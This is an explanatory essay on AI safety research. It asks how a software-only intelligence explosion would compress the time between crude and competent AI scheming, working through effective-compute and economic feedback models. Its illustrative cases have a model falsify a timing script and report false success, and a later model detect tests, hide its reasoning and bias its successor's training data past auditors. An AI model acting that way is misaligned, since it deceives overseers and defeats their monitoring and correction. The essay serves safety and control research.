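# How a software-only intelligence explosion would shorten the time between crude and competent AI scheming

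## What the window is, and why its length depends on how it is measured

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system deliberately hides its aims or actions from its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Some researchers expect AI systems to scheme clumsily before they can scheme well. If so, there would be a window in which developers would catch real schemers and could learn from them, until schemers became good enough to avoid detection. The length of this window depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, and growth could become much faster once AI systems do most AI research.

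### Crude and competent scheming

Researchers broadly agree on what "scheming" means. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, defines it in *Science of Scheming* as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, uses the same two criteria. A system is covert if it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight, and misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend or want. A model that openly ignores an instruction may be misaligned but is not covert, so the study uses the looser term "scheming-related" for such behaviour. Some writers use "scheming" only for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, which is one kind of scheming under the broader definition.

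Crude scheming is scheming that developers usually catch through ordinary monitoring, testing or reading of the model's reasoning. Suppose a company asks a model to make a slow program run faster. The model fails, edits the timing script to print a better number, and reports success. It writes in its reasoning that nobody will look at the script. An automated monitor flags the transcript within the hour, and an engineer confirms what happened.

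Competent scheming is scheming that the developer's best available oversight would probably miss. Suppose a later model selects training data for its successor and aims to pass on its own goals. It recognises when it is being tested and behaves impeccably. Its written reasoning contains only ordinary engineering considerations. Each batch of data leans slightly towards examples that favour the model's goals, and each choice has a plausible technical justification. Auditors sample the batches, question the model and approve it.

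The window is the time between the first crude scheming and the first competent scheming. Developers should know roughly when it begins, because they will have caught a model scheming. They probably won't know when it ends, because competent scheming is defined as the kind they would probably miss. A year without incidents could mean that models are honest or that they have become better at deceiving developers.

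Even when the window opens is open to dispute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to find out whether apes can learn language, which caused great excitement and then failed because of researcher bias, loose scientific practice and vagueness about what would count as evidence. It argues that the methods in use up to 2025 could not support strong claims either that current systems scheme or that they can't. A developer who waits for an undisputed first case may therefore start measuring the window too late.

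### What developers could do with the time

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued for using the interval in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk. Models at that time sometimes took small covert actions, so researchers had real examples to study. Hobbhahn estimated that around 90% of the reasoning the models wrote out was still mostly interpretable. The models were also not competent enough to do anything catastrophic. He expected all of this to get worse. More training pressure would make the written reasoning less readable, and smarter models would do more of their thinking without writing it down and get better at guessing what their testers were looking for.

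His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that training a new model does not destroy the old one. If the new model turned out to be unreadable, researchers could go back to its predecessor, work out what would have stopped that one from scheming, and apply the answer. Hobbhahn replied that this would mean holding the new model back for perhaps six months while the research got done, which he thought economically unrealistic. He also wanted the findings early enough to shape how developers train the next model, since he suspects that most scheming comes from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). Wiblin's approach is technically possible, so how much the window matters depends partly on whether developers facing competition are willing to wait.

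In *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research proposes a way to apply lessons from clumsy schemers to skilled ones. Researchers start with weak models, which are cheap to experiment on, and set up the training so that many of them scheme and get caught. They use the captured examples to improve their detection methods, to understand how scheming arises, and to produce more varied schemers. Once these tools work, the researchers apply them to slightly more capable models, repair whatever has stopped working, and repeat the process with stronger ones. They test fixes for scheming in the same way, starting with weak models.

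The proposal resembles a proof by induction, and Greenblatt lists its possible failures in those terms. The tools might never work on the weakest schemers. They might decay at each step faster than researchers can repair them. He considers this the most likely failure, because more capable schemers are harder to catch and more expensive to experiment on. Or capability might jump, skipping an intermediate step. Hobbhahn similarly expects techniques developed on current models to carry over in part to models of about human level, but not to superintelligence.

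All of this assumes that a usable interval exists, and the only evidence for that is judgment. In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) substantially before the overall danger reaches a similar level. These two points are not the ends of the window, but they mark a similar gap between early warning and serious danger. If developers make no special effort to reduce the danger, he estimates that it is roughly as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for systems that triple the pace of AI research, 5% for systems that multiply it by ten, and 25% for systems just able to automate the research fully. He adds that if models keep reasoning in readable text, overall risk is lower, but egregious misalignment might become plausible only when capabilities are already very high,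 which would make the warning period short.

### Three measures of one interval

Greenblatt's markers are levels of capability, and a developer could pass from one to the next in three years or three months. The length of the window therefore depends on how it is measured, and three measures are in common use.

Calendar time is the simplest measure of the window. It limits everything people do at human speed, such as reading an incident report, arguing about it, hiring auditors, or passing a law.

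Raw compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers perform in training or running models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI, the raw compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Researchers usually state such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

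Effective compute also counts improvements in software. Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. A better algorithm or better data shifts the curve to the left, because a developer now needs less compute to reach any given height. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the size of that shift the compute efficiency gain, and gives the standard definition:

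effective compute = compute efficiency gain × raw training compute

If new methods achieve with 10²⁶ operations what the old methods achieved with 10²⁷, the software is ten times as efficient, and a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 10²⁷ of effective compute, measured against the old software. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by this software gain, so their orders of magnitude add. The essay's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude. Raw compute adds another 0.7, for a total of about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year.

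Effective compute is the natural measure of the window because it tracks capability more closely than the other two, but it is imprecise. The essay's 80% range for annual software progress is twofold to fiftyfold. The size of a software gain can also depend on the size of the model. In one set of experiments the essay discusses, switching from an older type of neural network to a modern Transformer made training 6.3 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient at a scale thirty times larger. So a given improvement may not be worth a fixed number of orders of magnitude. Some improvements are hardly efficiency gains at all. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of ChatGPT, which came from turning an existing model into one that could hold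 an informative conversation. It is hard to say how much compute that was worth.

### From effective compute to calendar time

Once someone has fixed a gap in effective compute, the conversion to calendar time is a division:

calendar length (years) = effective-compute gap (orders of magnitude) ÷ growth rate (orders of magnitude per year)

*Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous Strawberry Calm, gives rough rates. It puts the historical rate at about three orders of magnitude every two years, or 1.5 a year, and suggests that the rate could reach six a year during an intelligence explosion. If the window is three orders of magnitude wide, it lasts two years at the historical rate (3 ÷ 1.5) and six months at the faster rate (3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 years).

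The three orders of magnitude are assumed for the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real gap. The LessWrong post equates them with one generation of GPT models, or about 50 IQ points, though it calls these conversions "super-rough". Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar estimate. In it, Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession, along with three times as many copies of the system and a 25% speed-up. Three orders of magnitude would then add about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for 50 IQ points. The two estimates may not be independent, because the LessWrong post credits its assumptions to others.

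The fast rate is four times the slow one, so it cuts the window's calendar length to a quarter whatever gap is assumed. A window one order of magnitude wide would shrink from eight months to two, and a window six orders wide would shrink from four years to one. The size of the gap determines whether the remaining time is long enough to be useful.

Estimates of the slow rate are fairly close. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year and Greenblatt uses about 1.2, so a three-order window would last between about 21 months and two and a half years at the ordinary pace. The fast rate, six orders in the first year after full automation of AI research, is much more contentious. It is Greenblatt's median guess, on the condition that the company goes as fast as it can, but the Epoch AI essay's author gives only about a 15% chance to even five orders of software progress in a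 year.

The simple division also assumes a steady rate, but the rate could easily change during a window. If a three-order window opened six months before the acceleration began, developers would cover 0.75 of an order at the old rate and the remaining 2.25 in four and a half months, taking ten and a half months in total. A window that opened and closed before the acceleration would not shrink at all. Assuming that scheming arises without anyone inducing it, the LessWrong post puts about 82% of the probability at or above the capability level where AI can automate AI research. This estimate rests on what the author calls "vibes". It also concerns scheming that lasts, because the author thinks developers would quickly get rid of any scheming they caught, so it bears more on when the window closes than on when it opens. Still, if it is roughly right, at least the later part of the window lies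 where progress could be fastest.

### What a software-only intelligence explosion would change

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the software-only version, all of the acceleration comes from better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods used to build AI systems, and the improved systems are better and faster at the next round of research. Whether each round would actually take less time than the last depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Holding hardware fixed is a simplification that isolates the effect of software. Forethought notes that the supply of chips would probably keep growing,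 which would make an explosion more likely.

Software can go round this loop faster than hardware because nothing has to be built. A developer who finds a better training method can use it in the next experiment, and as Chan and colleagues point out, an improved AI system can be used in the research almost immediately. A better chip can't be used until factories have made it and there is a data centre to house it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, as long as the whole window in the slow version of the example. Some steps in the software loop are also slow. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, so a six-month window would have room for about two in sequence.

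The claim is that a software-only intelligence explosion would shorten the window in calendar time but not in effective compute. The window would shrink even more in raw compute, because hardware would hardly grow during it. The table combines the worked example with Epoch AI's figure for the growth of raw training compute.

| Three-order window | Ordinary pace | Software-only explosion |
|---|---|---|
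| Growth of effective compute | 1.5 orders a year | 6 orders a year |
| Length in effective compute | 3 orders (1,000×) | 3 orders (1,000×) |
| Growth in raw compute per training run | about 1.4 orders (25×) | close to none |
| Length on the calendar | 2 years | 6 months |

The last row matters most to the people doing the oversight. If Greenblatt's ladder had six rungs of half an order of magnitude each, researchers would have four months on each rung at the ordinary pace and one month in the explosion. In that month they would have to train new schemers, catch them, and find out which of the previous month's methods had stopped working.

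There are four competing views of this claim. The first is that automated research would cut the window to months or even weeks, because the software feedback loop would overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second is that progress would stay slow enough to keep the window long, because research also needs scarce compute for experiments, long training runs and some work that AI cannot yet do. The third is that the AI labour that speeds up capability research would also speed up oversight, so a short window could contain as much safety work as a long one. The fourth is that the window does not span a fixed amount of progress, and could widen, narrow or nearly vanish depending on how AI systems gain their abilities and how developers respond to the schemers they catch.

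## The view that automated research would cut the window to months or weeks

The case for a window of months or weeks rests on two effects. Full automation would immediately make research faster, because a developer could employ far more researchers than it does now. The faster research would then produce better AI researchers, so the pace could keep rising. Published models differ in how much of the speed comes from the initial jump and how much from the later acceleration. The split affects how much the timing of the first crude scheming matters.

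### From better models to a larger workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a developer can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models write about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

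This view assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost no more to run than current ones. Forethought points out that the first such systems might be very expensive. If a model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The cost would then fall as the software improved.

This workforce's discoveries then increase the research labour available for the next round. If the AI researchers find a way to run the same model with less compute, the developer can run more copies on the same chips. If they find a better way to train models, each copy of the next model is a better researcher.

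Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI systems will be especially good at AI research. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he argues that companies can train models on small research tasks with checkable results, such as getting a small language model to a given error rate in half the time. Partial success is visible in these tasks, as it often isn't in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add up. He expects AI systems to be weakest at deciding how to run the largest experiments, which a company can try only a few times.

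This speedup could be offset because good ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling is quicker than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

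### The feedback loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues express the same contest in an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- E is effective research labour, which counts both the number of researchers and how good they are.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way.
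- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each past improvement slows the next one.

What matters for the window is the proportional growth rate, which tells us how long software takes to double. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = A^(−β) · E^λ

With a fixed human staff, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, and a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

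Full automation links the two quantities, because the software now supplies the labour. The simplest assumption is that they rise in proportion, so E = kA, where k is a constant. If software improves by letting a developer run twice as many copies on the same chips, this is plainly right. If it improves by making each copy smarter, the proportion is a guess, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable". Substituting kA for E gives

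dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays at a constant exponential rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. The ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the record of human research, before any AI system has automated the work.

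Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI. The study's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, though the uncertainty range extends below 1 for two of the subfields. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and the exponent 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

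They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone is improving training efficiency. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so developers would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. All nine doublings take about 17 months.

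The calculation can't hold indefinitely, because if doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They leave out shortages of compute and data, which could slow the loop much earlier.

### Why the date of the first crude scheming matters

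Suppose competent scheming requires six more doublings of software quality than crude scheming, a 64-fold improvement. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the window lasts 27 months. If the loop starts on the day the window opens, the window lasts about 15 months. If the loop has already produced nine doublings when the window opens, the window lasts less than six weeks.

The table extends the example to a smaller and a larger gap.

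| When crude scheming first appears | Gap of 3 doublings | Gap of 6 doublings | Gap of 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, constant pace | 13.5 months | 27 months | 54 months |
| As the loop starts | 10.5 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| After 3 doublings (10.5 months into the loop) | 4.7 months | 6.8 months | 8.1 months |
| After 9 doublings (17 months into the loop) | 4 weeks | under 6 weeks | 7 weeks |

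At a constant pace, a gap twice as large between crude and competent scheming takes twice as long to cross. Inside the loop, the size of the gap matters much less because the later doublings are so quick. Going from six doublings to twelve adds about three months if the window opens as the loop starts, and about a week if it opens after nine doublings. When the window opens matters far more. If the first crude schemer appears 17 months into the loop instead of ten and a half, a six-doubling window shrinks from nearly seven months to under six weeks. To work out how much time it had, a developer would therefore need to know where in the loop the gap began as well as how large it was.

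The 27 months in the first row counts software progress alone, but developers are also adding chips. If raw compute per training run keeps growing fivefold a year, the historical rate that Epoch AI reports, six doublings of effective compute take only about 14 months at the present pace of software progress. They take roughly as long, 15 months, if the loop starts when the window does and the supply of chips is frozen. At first, then, the loop in this calculation does little more than make up for the missing chips, and it shortens the window drastically only later.

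They also depend on r staying high for a long time. The six-week window ends after fifteen doublings, when software is about 33,000 times as good as at the start. If r falls along the way, as it probably would, the late windows would be longer than the table shows.

If the window opens well before full automation, it could escape most of this shortening. Greenblatt's forecasts give some idea of when the loop might start. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. In the later interview, he expected it around 2030 or 2031. The earlier automation arrives, the fewer crude schemers developers will have had a chance to catch while research was still moving at its ordinary pace.

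### If r is below 1

When r is below 1, the effect of the opening date reverses. Forethought works through a case in which automation has already cut the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the second takes 41 days, the third 55, the fourth 74 and the fifth 100. Progress is slowing, but software still becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. Greenblatt also said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that slowing progress can still be very fast if it started fast enough.

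On these numbers, a six-doubling window would last about 14 months if it opened at full automation and nearly three years if it opened three doublings later. The most dangerous time for a first crude schemer to appear would therefore be right after automation, and a developer that got through the first few months without one could expect a longer window afterwards. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and a window that opened at full automation would last about two and a half months.

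An r below 1 therefore rules out ever faster progress but doesn't guarantee a long window, because the window's length also depends on how fast research is moving when the loop begins. Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, while Forethought's one-month doubling time assumes that automation has already made research much faster.

### How large the initial jump could be

One argument for a large jump in the pace of progress starts from the reverse case. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much algorithmic progress an AI company would make if it had fewer researchers and much less working time but the same total compute. Someone who thinks it would make much less progress should also think that an army of fast automated researchers would make much more. This inference is suggestive, but it could fail if companies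 already have about as many researchers as their compute can support.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate the jump in the pace of research. They define full automation as the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They hold experiment compute fixed, so the pace rises by much less than 900 times.

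The simplest estimate comes from an economic model in which labour and compute contribute equally to research. In this model, making labour 30 times as fast multiplies progress by the square root of 30, about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only about 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate effort. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers, surveyed directly about the overall effect, gave answers that imply software progress about ten times as fast. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

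Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They reason that weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. They also assume that software has recently been doubling every three months. An eightfold jump cuts this to about eleven days, and six doublings then take a little over two months even if the pace never rises again. Without the jump they would take eighteen months. (A doubling does not mean quite the same thing here as in the earlier example, because Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies.)

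After the jump, progress hardly accelerates in Davidson and Houlden's median case. With r at 1.2 and their allowance for the difficulty of working in parallel, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% for Chan and colleagues. The two models have similar values of r, and much of the difference comes from λ. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast, so extra researchers would help each other more than they got in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.6 means that twice as many researchers would raise the pace by only about half, even before any shortage of compute.

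In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the window gets steadily shorter the further into the loop it opens. But in Davidson and Houlden's median case, a six-doubling window lasts about two months whether it opens just after full automation or several doublings later. On their estimate, developers should worry about whether they catch their first crude schemers before or after automation.

### The odds of compressing years into months

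Medians leave out most of the uncertainty, so Davidson and Houlden run a simulation many times, drawing different input values each time. The inputs that matter most are the initial jump, r, and how far software can improve.

They reach their median of 1.2 for r by adjusting an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, which comes from research on computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI researchers smarter, then raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably get worse as software matures. Several of these adjustments are judgment calls, so the simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and about 60% of the draws are above 1.

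To estimate the limits, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume that the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient just by matching people. Human learning is also far from ideal, since people live too briefly to see much data and spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession. Allowing for improvement on these points, they put the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. In the simulation, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so no run accelerates indefinitely.

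The results are as follows:

| Progress at recent rates | Compressed into a year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, including the part that normally comes from more chips. The simulation holds compute fixed and assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

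Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is three orders of magnitude, the same as the window in the earlier worked example. In their simulation, a window of that size within the fast stretch would have about a 60% chance of lasting a year or less, and about a 40% chance of lasting four months or less. There is also about a 10% chance of ten years of progress in four months, a pace that would cover three orders of magnitude in about five weeks. A window of months is therefore fairly likely in this model, while a window of weeks is possible but would require several factors to favor a fast explosion at once.

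The model could overstate the speed because it assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems are doing or to check that they are safe. It could also understate the speed because the supply of chips would probably keep growing. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion held both when they assumed that developers have to retrain AI systems from scratch and when they assumed that automation arrives gradually. They still call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

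### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt's forecasts, from his early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, are more aggressive. He guessed that the computing power he expected a leading company to have around 2029 or 2030 could run the equivalent of 100 million human workers. He cut this to about a million because matching the very best researchers would take extra computation.

He then assumed fewer copies running at higher speed. AI systems might think five times as fast as people and gain another factor of three by working around the clock. Passing easy subtasks to smaller, faster models might double their speed, and better coordination might double it again. The product is 60, which he rounded down to 50. That left 20,000 copies of a top researcher, each working at 50 times human speed. He compared them with a company of 2,000 to 5,000 people, whose combined output he thought equal to that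 of perhaps 200 to 400 top researchers.

When he put these figures into an economic model with limited compute, the result was algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as before. He thought this was probably too high and lowered his median estimate to about 20 times, or a bit less. Algorithms were improving by a little over half an order of magnitude a year at the time, so a twentyfold speedup would mean about ten orders of magnitude a year at first. At that rate, a window of three orders of magnitude would close in less than four months.

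Greenblatt expected progress to speed up at first and then slow as it neared the limits of software, totaling five or six orders of magnitude in the first year. He said most of this might come in the first six months. If so, a window spanning three orders of magnitude that opened at full automation would be shorter than the six months in the earlier worked example, which assumed a steady rate.

He was very uncertain. At his 25th percentile, progress after automation was barely faster than before, and the window would hardly shrink. At around his 75th or 80th percentile, progress was "completely insane". He also estimated that people had spent only about eight person-years on this kind of modelling, and said the models were based on a branch of economics never designed for such extreme conditions.

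His view of the size of the explosion had changed little by 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, his median forecast was four or five years of AI progress in a single year, which is also how he had translated six orders of magnitude in 2025. He compared five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3, released in 2020, to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because the number of chips could not grow at anything like the usual rate in one year, he thought that much progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. The forecasts in the two interviews come from the same person and much the same reasoning, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

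Greenblatt also argued in 2025 that lost time would be hard to make up in advance, because much of the alignment research he finds most promising involves experiments on powerful AI systems, which nobody can run until those systems exist. He expected extra time to help with AI control, the effort to stop AI systems doing serious harm even if they are scheming. He guessed that control might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 30% to 5% if developers could delay for a year, but only from 50% to 40% in a rushed scenario.

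## The view that research bottlenecks would keep the window long

An AI company that automated its research would gain millions of researchers but no extra chips. They would have to test their ideas on the same hardware as before, and a new model could still take months to train. On this view, software alone can't shorten the window much, because most of the new labour would have little useful to do. Past AI progress has also always come with growing compute, so past software gains may be a poor guide to what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

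### How scarce compute could cap research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of labour and compute for experiments:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort.
- K is compute for experiments and L is labour, human or automated.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute.
- σ (sigma) measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other.

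If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, but if σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and additional researchers contribute nothing without more compute.

When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour is added. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If compute and labour are both one unit, F is 1. If labour rises to a thousand units and compute stays the same, F is just under 2, and more labour can't raise it past 2.

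In the feedback loop, F takes the place of research labour. Once F stops growing, better software no longer leads to more research, and progress slows as it would with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, above 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves, which would mean human researchers could set off an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

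### Two estimates of σ

The paper estimates that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58. The estimate uses 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies shifted their spending heavily towards compute, so the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

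The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, so the price of an experiment rises as models grow. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This suggests that researchers can't replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, and although the model doesn't allow a negative σ, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

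So the same spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

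### How low σ would have to be

Whether σ is above or below 1 affects whether progress could accelerate indefinitely. But a limited burst of progress would be enough to shorten the window, so the maximum speed of progress matters more here. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, unlimited AI labour could still make software progress up to about 30 times as fast as it is now.

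The table applies this to the earlier six-doubling window, assuming equal weights for labour and compute and unlimited AI labour from the day the window opens. At today's research effort, the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Research effort can't rise past the ceiling and ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last (β = 1), and all six together take 63 times as long as the first.

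| σ | Ceiling on research effort, compared with today | Shortest possible window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 12 years |
| 0.7 | 5 times | nearly 5 years |
| 0.83 | about 30 times | about 9 months |
| 0.89 | about 300 times | about 1 month |

The first two windows are longer than the 27 months that six doublings take at a constant pace, because companies sustain today's pace by adding staff and chips every year. A real company would keep buying chips, so twelve years is not a forecast. The length of the windows also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute is therefore given a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from about 30 to about 8, and the shortest window grows from nine months to about three years.

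Research bottlenecks would thus keep the window long if σ is near zero, as in the second estimate, but would have little effect if σ is only slightly below 1.

One reply is that better software reduces the compute an experiment needs. But if experiments have to keep up with the best models, the number the company can run stays the same, because the same software also lets it train a more capable model with its chips.

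A better reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. But today's pace already reflects their current skill at extrapolating, so they would have to keep getting better at it to keep raising the limit on progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and could plausibly improve, but think the question needs more data.

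AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts and expresses good judgement as a multiplier on compute. It estimates that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. An existing forecasting model used about eight points per doubling. With the faster rate, better judgement alone makes progress accelerate in 88% of that model's simulations, up from 51%. The result depends on assumptions about the parts of research judgement that *TasteVal* didn't measure.

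### Why r may be too high

Even if compute doesn't cap research, r could be lower than the values that give the shortest windows. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Their 90% intervals for r in three subfields of AI are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21.

These ranges are too wide to show whether the window would be short. The widest of the low intervals runs from an r of 0.38 to 2.71. If the loop starts as the window opens, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a β of 1, six doublings take about six and a half months at the top of that interval and eight and a half years at the bottom.

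Estimates of r are uncertain partly because nobody has a good count of research labour. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who published papers in a subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. Chan and colleagues point out that this could bias the estimate of r in either direction.

Growing compute is more likely to have pushed the estimate of r up. Researchers made their software discoveries while their chips were multiplying, so some of the progress credited to research effort may have come from hardware. Davidson illustrates this with two estimates for image recognition. Epoch AI found that software efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which measured progress towards one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Because r counts software doublings, using the slower figure multiplies r by 9/16. Davidson and Houlden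 make a cut of about this size, from 3 to 1.7, to allow for fixed hardware.

The same cut would reduce Chan and colleagues' average r from 1.39 to 0.78. A six-doubling window that opened when the loop started would then last almost three and a half years, compared with 15 months in their calculation. This estimate is rough, because the correction comes from image recognition and may not apply to other fields. Some other corrections would raise r, such as Davidson and Houlden's for improvements made after a model's main training.

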